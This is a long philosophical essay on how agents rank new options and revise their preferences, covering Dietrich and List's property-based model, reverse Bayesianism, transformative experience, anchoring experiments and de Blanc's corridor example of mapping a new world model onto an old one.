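| Salient with chocolate | big, medium, small | big, medium, small, chocolate-offering |
| Weighing relation | {big} > {medium} > {small} | {big, chocolate-offering} > {medium, chocolate-offering} > {small, chocolate-offering}; all bundles without "chocolate-offering" tie |

Suppose the basket holds a big banana and a small apple. If Coco's concerns change, he perceives both fruits as the empty bundle, so they tie. If his concerns are constant, he perceives them as {big} and {small}, which also tie. When the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear, Coco takes the banana under both structures.

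Dietrich and List call two reasons structures behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same choices in every context. They prove that every reasons structure is behaviourally equivalent to one in which the same properties are salient in every context. They construct it by making all context properties salient everywhere, along with every property that was salient in any context of the original structure. Each perceived bundle then includes all the context properties of its context, which determine what was salient there in the original structure. The new weighing relation compares two bundles from the same context by removing the properties that were not originally salient there and applying the old relation to the rest.

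So choices alone can never show that an agent's concerns vary, unless the observer restricts which explanations are allowed. For example, if only properties of the fruit itself may be salient, the observer can no longer use the explanation in which Coco's concerns stay constant.

The two explanations can still differ in what they let an observer predict. Suppose every chocolate-free basket on record held only big and small fruit, and a new one holds a medium apple and a small banana. If Coco's concerns change, he perceives both fruits as the empty bundle, as he did with earlier fruit, so the semi-courageous and courageous predictors forecast that he will take either. If his concerns are constant, he perceives the fruits as {medium} and {small}, a pair he has not faced before, so these predictors make no forecast.

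### Explanations that fit any choices

Adding more specific properties to the list makes the record easier to fit but harder to learn from. Dietrich and List call a property maximally specific if only one option in one context has it, such as being the apple in Monday's basket. A list of all such properties fits any choices, so using it makes the claim that the agent has some reasons structure impossible to refute.

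A less extreme list contains properties such as "being the apple", which the apple has in every context. With this list, the model explains exactly the choices that some preference relation explains. The classical theory is therefore the special case in which the agent cares only about which option each one is. It cannot rank the pineapple because no old option had the property of being the pineapple.

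Dietrich and List respond to the charge that relying on such a list is ad hoc by citing Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, who argued that scientists can test a theory only together with auxiliary assumptions. When Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and postulated an unseen planet, Vulcan. Physicists eventually replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's.

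Dietrich and List add that the classical theory also relies on an auxiliary assumption about what the options are. If an item counts as a different option each time it is offered, so that Monday's apple and Tuesday's apple are different options, then no option ever appears on two menus. Whatever the agent chooses, some preference relation will then fit those choices.

This puts the model on an equal footing with the classical theory, but it does not help an observer decide between age and experience. Before he proposed Vulcan, Le Verrier had postulated another unseen planet to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. They looked for Vulcan too, but it was not there. A theorist who postulates a salient property likewise needs evidence for it besides the choices that prompted the idea.

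### Evidence for one property over another

Dietrich and List suggest several kinds of evidence, including parsimony. Other things being equal, an explanation should use few salient properties, change them as little as possible between contexts, and rank few bundles. These aims can conflict. If Coco's concerns change between contexts, at most three properties are salient at a time, but if they stay constant, four always are. For the voter, caring only about age is as simple as caring only about experience. Parsimony favours either over caring about both, though many voters surely do.

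Another criterion is that a salient property should make an observable difference to choices. Roughly, Dietrich and List count a property as revealed to be salient if adding it to or removing it from one of two bundles can turn a chosen bundle into one the agent does not choose. The comparisons have to come from contexts with the same context properties. For example, someone's choice of moisturizer over sunscreen on a cloudy day is no evidence about whether protection from ultraviolet light is salient to them on a sunny day.

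The test requires options that differ in the property being tested but are otherwise alike. To find out whether age matters to the voter, an observer would have to compare candidates from different age groups with the same experience, and the original candidates include no such pair. Dietrich and List therefore restrict this definition to sets of contexts rich enough to provide the necessary comparisons. An observer who can run experiments may be able to create the missing options.

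AI researchers have met the same difficulty when training agents. Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made this much less common. Stuart Armstrong's term "model splintering" covers such cases, and also cases where a better world model divides an old concept, as with jade. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, trained systems to learn several concepts that all fit the training data but give different answers on new, unlabelled cases. This can reveal the ambiguity before it causes a mistake, but further information is needed to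 tell which concept the designers intended.

The observer can ask a person which property they care about. Dietrich and List accept verbal reports as evidence, but people can be wrong about their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, yet none of them mentioned position as a reason. It may be better to ask the voter to choose between an imaginary Ruth and an imaginary Sam. The voter then does not have to explain the choice, although people do not always choose as they say they would.

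### Red cups and umbrellas

Dietrich and List can use the difference test to reply to Schwarz's example of the coffee drinker and the red cups. If she would still take the coffee in a blue cup, the colour is not salient to her. Even if the café never changes its cups, there can be a fact about what she would choose if it did.

This reply also avoids the circularity of defining salient properties as reasons, because the difference test doesn't mention reasons. Schwarz himself tentatively suggests that a reason is something that makes an object better or worse than an otherwise similar one, which is nearly the same idea.

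However, the reply doesn't explain how attention is connected to salience, so Schwarz's doubt about that connection still stands. Dietrich and List suggest that framing can change people's preferences by directing their attention to different properties. But a customer can stare at a red cup without its colour affecting her choice, or be influenced by a colour she barely notices. If a salient property is one that makes a difference, then how far attention determines salience is an empirical question.

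Suppose an observer explains why someone carries an umbrella by treating "rain" and "umbrella" as the salient properties, with {rain, umbrella} ranked above {rain}, and the empty bundle above {umbrella}. This correctly predicts an umbrella on wet days and none on dry ones. Another explanation, that the person cares about staying dry and, less strongly, about having their hands free, makes the same predictions. But if the person walks through a covered arcade on a wet day, the first explanation predicts that they will keep the umbrella up, while the second predicts that they will put it away.

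Schwarz thinks the rain explanation confuses two roles that reasons can play: being something that ultimately matters to the person, and indicating that an option will promote what matters. He argues that Dietrich and List model only reasons that ultimately matter. Their theory of prospects can take account of the rain, because rain affects the probability of getting wet, but the theory doesn't represent the rain as a reason.

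This limits the model as a theory of reasons, but keeping the two roles apart is useful for ranking new options. Under a roof, rain is no longer a reason to use an umbrella, but the person still wants to stay dry. To predict what the person will do in the arcade, an observer has to identify that wish and know what the person believes about the roof.

### Differences that justify a preference

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome asks which differences between outcomes could make it rational to prefer one to the other. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly.

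These preferences form a cycle, which disappears if staying at home after refusing the mountains and staying at home after refusing Rome count as different outcomes. But distinguishing outcomes in this way can remove any cycle. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about his return, yet prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb could say that Fiat shares are one outcome when the alternative is Renault and another when it is Volkswagen. If such distinctions are always allowed, no preferences can violate the requirement of transitivity.

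Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Maurice has a justifier if staying at home really would be cowardly, but Herb has none because the other shares on offer do not affect the return on Fiat. Applied to Dietrich and List's properties, the principle would exclude being the apple in Monday's basket, and presumably being grue.

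The principle requires a view about which preferences are rational. Broome accepts this and uses it to argue against the Humean view that any preferences are rational if they are consistent with one another and don't rest on false beliefs. Filipović objects that it is hard to identify justifiers without assuming the answer. Suppose Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having refused to visit any. Deciding whether this feeling is a justifier requires knowing whether it changes the value of staying at home. But that depends on whether Maurice can rationally treat the two ways of staying at home as different, which is what the principle was supposed to settle.

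Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses a more permissive test by the philosopher James Dreier. The test is whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, as it is when Rome is the alternative, to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, but the preference would show that he cares about what he is refusing. Mamou objects that the test can check the wrong comparison. Someone with the same cycle may dislike visiting Rome only when she could have stayed at home, and have no special feelings about refusing to go mountaineering. Testing every such comparison would be very demanding for the agent.

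Broome's principle is more useful to an adviser than to a forecaster. A hotel guest may refuse room 13 out of superstition. The room number is not a justifier, but a forecaster who ignores it will predict the guest's choice wrongly. The voter, too, may have been choosing candidates for their grey hair. A forecaster who discovers this should predict a vote for Ruth. An adviser who thinks experience justifies a preference but age does not should still recommend Sam.

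## Properties the agent had not considered before

An observer may know every property that an agent cares about and still be unable to tell how she would rank a new option, because the option has a property she has never thought about. This happens when the shopper learns that some shirts come from sweatshops. Suppose that until now only fit and price were salient to her, and fit mattered more. The table lists four shirts in her order of preference at that point.

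| Shirt | Fits | Cheap | From a sweatshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | yes | yes | yes |
| White | yes | no | no |
| Blue | no | yes | no |
| Green | no | no | yes |

When the property of coming from a sweatshop becomes salient to her, Axiom 2 requires her to keep preferring white to blue, because neither shirt has it. Axiom 2 does not constrain the other five pairs. If she also satisfies Axiom 3, she must keep preferring grey to green, because both come from sweatshops. Neither axiom constrains the four comparisons between a shirt that comes from a sweatshop and one that doesn't, which are the ones she is likely to find difficult.

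New shirts that were not made in a sweatshop are no harder to rank than before. But if an expensive pink shirt that fits was made in one, her old preferences do not determine how it compares with the white one.

The pair that Axiom 2 protects also depends on how the theorist describes the new property. Suppose the property that becomes salient is coming from a factory with decent conditions. The white and blue shirts have this property, so Axiom 2 protects the preference for grey over green instead. If both properties become salient together, Axiom 2 protects nothing, because every shirt has one of them. Axiom 3 protects the same two pairs under all three descriptions, but Dietrich and List do not defend it as a general requirement.

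### Hidden dispositions and new judgements

In Dietrich and List's model, the full set of properties already includes coming from a sweatshop, and the weighing relation ranks bundles that contain it. Taken literally, this means the shopper had a ranking of sweatshop shirts before she had heard of sweatshops. That ranking might have been a disposition that nothing had yet triggered.

This is plausible if the new property matters to her because of an older concern. Perhaps she has always avoided cafés that mistreat their staff. Being made in a sweatshop is then a new instance of a property she has weighed before, and an observer who knows about the cafés could predict that she will think less of the grey shirt.

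It is less plausible that the agent's ranking was there all along when no older concern applies to the new property. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2018) distinguishes two ways of being unaware of something. A distracted cook may forget to ask how salty a dish will taste, but could have considered it. Dietrich uses the term "radical unawareness" for cases where the person could not have done so, such as a flavour unlike any they have experienced. The cook probably has a settled attitude to salt, but someone who has yet to taste the new flavour may have no such attitude to it, and how much they come to like it may depend on whether they first taste it at a feast or in a hospital. They would then have several dispositions, one for each way of first tasting the flavour, rather than a single existing ranking.

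Alternatively, the agent may form the missing part of the weighing relation only when it first considers the property. The relation can still be stable in a weaker sense if the agent adds new comparisons without reversing old ones. This weaker stability is enough for Axiom 2, which concerns only bundles that the agent could already rank. But it gives a forecaster no basis for predicting how the agent will rank options that have the new property. An adviser also cannot appeal to the agent's existing preferences, and has to argue about how much the property ought to count.

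### Reverse Bayesianism

Awareness growth affects beliefs as well as preferences, and most theories of it concern beliefs. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) model an agent who discovers a new consequence, a new act, or a new link between acts and consequences. A state of the world in their model specifies what each available act would lead to, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two.

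Reverse Bayesianism assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility both before and after the discovery, and that if two acts have the same consequences in all the new states, the agent ranks them by the old states, as before. The second assumption resembles Axiom 3, which also ignores whatever two options share. It follows that the probabilities of the old states keep their ratios. The theory gets its name because it adds possibilities and scales down the probabilities of the old ones, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning eliminates possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

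Suppose the shopper orders a shirt by post and thinks it is 60% likely to fit and 40% likely to be too small. Then she discovers that the dye in some shirts causes a rash, which she had never considered. If she gives this new outcome a probability of 10%, the other two fall to 54% and 36%. If she gives it 50%, they fall to 30% and 20%. In each case, the ratio between the probabilities of the two original outcomes stays at 3 to 2.

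The rule does not determine which probability to give the rash. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's initial probabilities either. In their theorem, the new utility function agrees with the old one on the old consequences, but the utility of the rash is unconstrained. Suppose a shirt that fits is worth 10 and one that is too small is worth 0. Before she considered a rash, the postal order was worth 6, so she preferred it to a shirt in a local shop worth 5. With a 10% chance of a rash, the order is worth 5.4 plus a tenth of the utility of the rash. She should still order the shirt if a rash is worth more than −4, and buy the local one if it is worth less.

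Sometimes a discovery also eliminates an old possibility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in a sequel also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe an injured athlete who thinks a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month instead of next year. He then learns that the drug is highly addictive, so taking it would rule out competing next month and might end his career. In such cases they apply the rule only to states the agent considered possible both before and after the discovery. The athlete has only one such state, so there is no ratio to preserve.

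Karni and Vierø's approach also keeps the agent's ranking of gambles over old consequences fixed. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) points out that research on games between players with limited awareness implicitly makes the same assumption. Dietrich and List give an example that casts doubt on this assumption, in which a businessman survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. Their model allows his ranking of old outcomes to change, provided that at least one of those outcomes has a newly salient property.

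### Dietrich's three rules

Dietrich lets an agent revise the set of outcomes, which brings the theory closer to the shopper's situation. The shopper used to think of "a cheap shirt that fits" as one outcome, and now she divides it into two, depending on where the shirt comes from. In each context the agent has a list of outcomes and a list of states, and either list may be coarse or incomplete.

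Dietrich's theorem generalizes the theory of expected utility that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Six axioms modelled on Savage's hold if and only if the agent maximizes expected utility in every context and revises its attitudes by three rules:

- For outcomes that the agent conceives in both of two contexts, the utilities in one context equal those in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.
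- For events that the agent conceives in both contexts, the probabilities in one are proportional to those in the other.
- Enough events have the same probability in every context. "Enough" means that such events can divide up the possibilities as finely as one likes, as the results of longer and longer series of coin tosses do.

The second rule corresponds to reverse Bayesianism. The first preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between old outcomes. For example, if three shirts have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, then after a discovery they could have utilities of 10, 20 and 30, but not 1, 3 and 4. An agent who scores outcomes by their position in the ranking would therefore break the first rule if a new shirt ranked just above the lowest one.

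The first rule does not guarantee a single utility scale across contexts. Suppose a shopper thinks about shirts and coats in one context, coats and shoes in a second, and shoes and shirts in a third. The shopper values upgrading a shirt as much as upgrading a coat in the first context, upgrading a coat as much as upgrading shoes in the second, and upgrading shoes twice as much as upgrading a shirt in the third. If each kind of clothing comes in only two qualities, any two contexts share only two outcomes, and the rule holds. But no single utility scale fits all three contexts. Dietrich's agent can therefore be less stable than an agent with one weighing function.

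The theorem does not determine the utility of a newly conceived outcome, because the first rule covers only outcomes that the agent conceives in both contexts. When the shopper splits "a cheap shirt that fits" in two, both parts are new. If the undivided outcome had a utility of 6, she may give the parts utilities of 8 and 0, or even 2 and 1, in which case learning more about the shirt lowers its utility whichever kind it turns out to be.

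Dietrich also defines a stricter, "classical" kind of agent, for whom the utility of a coarse outcome is a weighted average of the utilities of its parts. Even this condition does not determine how much the new property matters. If sweatshop shirts have a weight of a quarter and the average is 6, the utilities of a sweatshop shirt and another shirt could be 0 and 8, −6 and 10, or 6 and 6. The theorem does not require agents to be classical, and Dietrich doubts that someone who cannot conceive of the parts could value the whole as if they had averaged them.

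### Discoveries that change old beliefs

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can be evidence about old ones. Suppose your partner claims to be working late, but you see her go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, and this change is not irrational.

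The same thing can happen when a discovery only divides old possibilities more finely. In another of their examples, you expect a film in French or German and wonder whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. You then realize the difficulty of the language matters too. You know the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect simple language, which you associate with thrillers. If you began with even odds, you might now think a thriller 62% likely.

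A defender of the rule could divide each change into two steps, in which the agent first becomes aware of more while the ratios stay the same, and then changes her beliefs in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing would prompt the second step, since no further evidence arrives.

In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) compares two cases with the same structure. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you give this possibility a probability of 20%, it is natural to give Bob and the landlord 40% each. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these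 coins show Stonehenge instead. You should still give heads 50%, so any probability you give Stonehenge has to come from the lion alone.

In both cases, one of two equally likely possibilities turns out to have a second version, but preserving the old ratio is right only in the case of the singer. A rule based only on the structure of the possibilities therefore cannot be right in both cases. Mahtani concludes that a theory of awareness growth must include the attitudes an agent is already disposed to have towards possibilities it has not considered. This does for beliefs what treating the weighing relation as a hidden disposition does for preferences.

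Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by separating the change in what an agent can conceive from the assignment of new probabilities. He holds that a theory needs an account of the first before it can state a rule for the second. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that becoming aware of something always consists in drawing finer distinctions, which orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate unchanged. In a preliminary note, *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) considers an agent that has several candidate sets of probabilities and uses the one it trusts most. A discovery may lead the agent to trust a different set. To an observer, the agent then appears to violate reverse Bayesianism, even though it has followed that rule in revising every set and its trust in each.

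Steele and Stefánsson doubt that any general rule of this kind exists, because there is no clear boundary between the beliefs that a discovery affects and those it leaves alone. Their point also limits Axiom 2, since the version for uncertain prospects protects a preference only if the newly salient properties have zero probability under both prospects. A shopper who has just heard about sweatshops rarely knows where a given shirt comes from. If she takes a low price as a sign of a sweatshop, she may come to prefer an expensive shirt to a cheap one she used to like better. The axiom permits this even if neither shirt comes from a sweatshop.

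### Experiences one has not had

If motivation requires qualitative understanding, the shopper may have to understand what working in a sweatshop is like before sweatshops affect her preferences. A vivid description might be enough, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can understand some experiences only by having them. Her examples include tasting durian fruit for the first time, seeing colour after a life without it, and having a child.

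Paul argues that choosing rationally in the standard way requires assigning values to possible outcomes. If the value of an outcome depends on what it will be like for you, and you cannot know this beforehand, you cannot assign the value. Having a child may also change what you care about, so you may later judge the choice by different values from the ones you have now.

Dietrich and List's formula gives a preference about having a child even when the person cannot yet understand what parenthood is like. If qualitative understanding is necessary for motivation, what parenthood is like is not salient to that person, so the formula ranks having a child by its other properties, such as cost and lost sleep. This ranking may predict the person's choice correctly and still be poor advice, because the omitted property could turn out to matter more than all the others.

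Richard Pettigrew replies in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) that you can treat ignorance of your own utilities like any other uncertainty. Suppose 70% of people with tastes like yours love durian and 30% hate it, and that eating it would be worth 10 to you if you loved it and −8 if you hated it. Its expected utility is 4.6, so you should choose it over a pineapple worth 4. Paul objects that relying on statistics about other people means setting aside your own perspective, which seems inauthentic when you are deciding whether to become a parent. For experiences that change your values, Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes giving weight to the utilities of your past, present and future selves.

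Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree with Paul that transformative experiences involve an unusual kind of ignorance. A future parent may be unable even to list the experiences they might have, let alone know which to expect. For example, they may not know that there is a kind of tiredness in which one can still function reasonably well. But they can still choose rationally, because they can have expectations about how they would value parenthood if they were more aware. If they are certain that only their awareness will grow, the value they now give an outcome should equal the probability-weighted average of the values they may later give it.

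*Beyond Uncertainty* supports a related principle for preferences with the example of someone who wants to go to the beach but predicts that greater awareness would make them prefer to stay at home. This person should be willing to pay now to avoid changing their mind later. They would be paying to act on less information, which seems irrational if only their awareness is going to change.

Both replies explain how to use a forecast of one's future values, but neither provides the forecast. Pettigrew's durian eater relies on evidence from other people who have tasted the fruit, but the first person to taste a new flavour has no such evidence.

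### Pricing an unfamiliar noise

Experiments on pricing test whether people already have definite values for unfamiliar things. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played 132 students a harsh, high-pitched noise for 30 seconds. They asked some students whether, hypothetically, they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and asked others about 50 cents. The students then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. Those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60.

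This part of the result is arbitrary, but both groups were coherent in asking for more money for longer noises. In another experiment, students heard three different noises, and the price they considered first continued to affect how much they asked to be paid for later noises.

The pattern was similar for ordinary goods. Business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, considered whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products, and then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball.

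Later studies have produced mixed results. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only weak effects with goods and lotteries. But Sangsuk Yoon, Nathan Fong and Angelika Dimoka (2019) combined earlier data with new replications and concluded that arbitrary prices generally affect what people will pay. Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides (2021) conducted a meta-analysis of studies of both buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect on average. The original noise experiment therefore probably overstates how easily a number can change the value people put on something, but the effect does not seem to be a chance result from one laboratory.

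The students in the noise experiment had already heard the noise when they named their prices, so they had a qualitative understanding of it. They knew what it was like and that a longer noise was worse, but apparently not how much money would make up for it. Some may have taken the first price as a hint about what was reasonable, which would have changed their beliefs rather than their values. That explanation works less well for the keyboard, because the students knew where the number came from.

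If the effect is real, the ranking of trade-offs between a new property and an old one depends on an incidental number, which makes the hidden-disposition reading of the weighing relation doubtful for them. The reading is more plausible for comparisons along the new property alone, though even whether that property counts for or against an option is not always settled. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2006), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them $2. When the students learned that the reading would be free, 35% of the first group wanted to attend, compared with 8% of the second.

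The shopper may therefore be sure that she prefers a shirt from a decent factory to an otherwise identical one from a sweatshop, but have no view yet on how much extra she would pay for it. The first price she sees on such a shirt may help form that view, and if the noise experiments are a guide, it may still affect what she pays for the next one.

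## Mapping new outcomes onto old ones, compared with reapplying properties

A defender of the classical theory can say that the shopper always preferred shirts from decent factories, and that hearing about sweatshops only taught her more about which shirts those are. Her preferences can then still be over outcomes, as long as the theorist describes the outcomes in enough detail. De Blanc also bases preferences on outcomes, but his agent no longer believes in its old outcomes and has to map the new ones onto them.

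### Fixed preferences over finer outcomes

The classical strategy is to divide each option into finer outcomes, such as "the grey shirt, from a sweatshop" and "the grey shirt, from a decent factory", and to assume that the agent has a fixed ranking of these outcomes. The grey shirt itself is then an uncertain prospect, and the agent's preferences between shirts change only when the agent gets new information about which outcome each shirt will yield.

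The economists Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus* (1977), defend fixed preferences, arguing that no other approach explains as much. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), describe two of Stigler and Becker's examples. People who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s wanted social distinction and gave the pads up once they stopped providing it, so their tastes did not change. Heroin users want euphoria, but each dose makes euphoria harder to produce later, so they take more and more heroin even though their desire for euphoria has not grown.

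Explanations like these can be used to rank new options. Someone who wants distinction will rank a new jacket by how much distinction it brings. But distinction then plays the same role as a salient property in Dietrich and List's model. If the finer outcomes are just a long list, the strategy implies that the agent already ranks the pineapple somewhere, but it gives an observer no way to find out where.

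### Four objections and the classical replies

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List object that information cannot explain every change of preference. To learn about sweatshops by Bayes's rule, the shopper must have given them some probability before she had heard of them. A classical theorist can reply that she gave some probability to a catch-all outcome, "the shirt has some important feature I haven't thought of". This lets her learn about sweatshops, but the utility of the catch-all does not determine the utility of a sweatshop shirt, so she still has to rank that shirt.

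Another objection concerns dynamic consistency, which means carrying out one's earlier plans when nothing unexpected happens. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine inside will tempt him and reverse his preference against drinking. Suppose he would most like to go in and drink lemonade with his friends. If his preferences over whole sequences of choices were fixed, he could safely do so.

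The best classical reply is to include the temptation in the outcome. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer model agents who are worse off when they have to resist temptation. Drinking lemonade while resisting wine is then a worse outcome than drinking lemonade where there is no wine, so the man may stay out even if he is sure he would resist. This explains his behaviour without changing his preferences, but it requires distinguishing outcomes even more finely.

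Dietrich and List also object that learning is usually irreversible. Once information has ruled out an outcome, further learning cannot bring it back, but people's preferences can switch back and forth. William's switch whenever chocolate is brought into or taken out of the room. The reply is that information about a changing world can reverse a preference many times. Someone may want an umbrella in the morning, not at noon, and again at night, because the weather changes. The theorist can treat William the same way by distinguishing "a big banana near chocolate" from "a big banana with no chocolate about".

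But these distinctions multiply the number of outcomes. Ten kinds of fruit and ten yes-or-no circumstances give 10,240 outcomes, and the agent needs a preference between every two of them. Dietrich and List's final objection is that this is psychologically implausible. The theorist keeps preferences simple in one respect, by holding them fixed, but has to attribute a far more complicated set of beliefs and preferences to the agent.

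A classical theorist can reply that nobody needs to store such a ranking as a list, because a short formula can rank a huge number of outcomes. This is a good reply to the objection about size, but the formula has to calculate an outcome's utility from some of its features, so the theorist has in effect gone back to properties. Economists who regard utility as a summary of behaviour can avoid the psychological objection, but a summary of past behaviour does not rank new options.

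The objections show the drawbacks of the classical strategy but do not refute it, since a theorist who is free to choose the outcomes can fit almost any behaviour. Strohmaier and Messerli add that heroin acts directly on the brain, so it plausibly changes some preferences by means other than information. They still recommend looking for an explanation like Stigler and Becker's before concluding that someone's tastes have changed.

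There are also intermediate positions. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three models. In the first, which is the classical strategy and the most restrictive, only the agent's information changes. In the second, prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, fundamental desires can also change.

### De Blanc's map between world models

Dividing outcomes more finely works only if the new outcomes are subdivisions of the old ones. When an agent replaces its world model, they may not be. A quantum state, for example, is not a more detailed description of an arrangement of classical atoms. De Blanc therefore looks for a map, φ, from the states of the new model to those of the old. The map is probabilistic, so one new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. The utility of a new state s is then

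U₁(s) = the sum, over all old states t, of φ(t | s) × U₀(t),

where φ(t | s) is the probability that the map assigns to t, and U₀ is the old utility function.

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of states that the agent cannot observe directly. Each model specifies how the agent's actions change the state and what the agent is likely to observe in each state. Both models have the same available actions and possible observations.

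If the two models had exactly the same structure, the map should match each state to its counterpart. When they are only similar, de Blanc wants the map to come as close to this as possible. He also constructs a second map, from old states to new ones, and requires each model to be able to simulate the other. To simulate the new model, the agent translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the result back. This result should agree with the new model's own prediction, and the old model should also predict the right observations for the translated state. The same tests apply in the opposite direction.

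De Blanc measures disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how badly one set of probabilities predicts events that follow another. For example, if someone gives a fair coin a 75% probability of landing heads, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical, and infinite if the prediction rules out something that can happen. De Blanc adds up the divergences for all states and actions in both directions, along with those for observations, and chooses the two maps that minimize the total.

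### The corridor

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth cell has a utility of 1 and the others 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc searched for the best maps by starting from random values and improving them step by step. The search found several solutions that small changes could not improve, and the table shows the map from the best of ten runs. It splits the middle new cell almost evenly between the two inner old cells. The last two columns describe the new cells by their properties, which de Blanc does not use.

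| New cell | Old counterpart | Translated utility | At the right end | Three steps from the left end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 2 | cell 2 | 0 | no | no |
| 3 | cell 2 (0.503) or cell 3 (0.496) | 0 | no | no |
| 4 | cell 3 | 0 | no | yes |
| 5 | cell 4 | 1 | yes | no |

The observations determine how the map treats the ends. If the map sent new cell 4 entirely to old cell 4, the old model would predict that the agent sees the right end, but the agent sees neither end in new cell 4, so the divergence would be infinite.

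The fit is poor between the end cells. If the agent moves right from new cell 3, the old model has it start in cell 2 or cell 3, with about equal probability, and move to cell 3 or cell 4. Translating the result back gives a 36% chance of new cell 4, where the agent actually ends up, and a 50% chance of new cell 5. Translating new cell 3 into the old model and back recovers it only 28% of the time, although De Blanc's remark that this process nearly recovers the original state is true of the end cells.

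The poor fit does no harm here, because only the right end has utility. It would affect an agent that valued every step to the right, with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the old cells. The new cells would have utilities of 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The extra cell would make each of the two middle steps worth half as much as before, whether or not the agent had any reason to value them less.

### The corridor with properties

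In the old corridor, the fourth cell was both at the right end and three steps from the left end, so we cannot tell from the old utilities which property the agent cares about. In the new corridor, the fifth cell is at the right end, while the fourth is still three steps from the left end.

De Blanc thinks the agent should most plausibly stand at the right end of the corridor. He allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might instead stand one step short because the corridor is longer than expected. His method chooses the right end, but it uses no evidence about the agent's goal. The map depends only on the two models, so it would be the same for any utility function.

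Suppose the agent is a robot attached by a cable to the left end of the corridor, and its builders chose the fourth cell because there the cable is fully extended but not strained. The fourth cell is then also the right choice in the new corridor. De Blanc's method still sends the robot to the fifth, because the old utility function doesn't record the builders' reason.

A property-based agent that cares only about the cable chooses correctly. If both properties are salient, the weighing relation has to compare the bundle {right end} with the bundle {three steps from the left}, and the old preferences do not settle this comparison. De Blanc's method settles it anyway, so its answer is more definite than the agent's known concerns can justify.

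### Perception and translation

Dietrich and List's "double-ontology" reading makes it possible to write the two methods in nearly the same form. In each context C, a perception function p assigns to every actual option x the option as the agent perceives it, p(x). The agent's preferences are then given by

x ≿ y in context C if and only if p(x) ≥ p(y),

where ≥ is a fixed ranking of perceived options. Someone who perceives a caffè latte and an Australian flat white as the same drink is indifferent between them. If they learn to tell the two apart, the same fixed ranking may put one above the other. In the property-based version, p(x) is the set of salient properties that x has.

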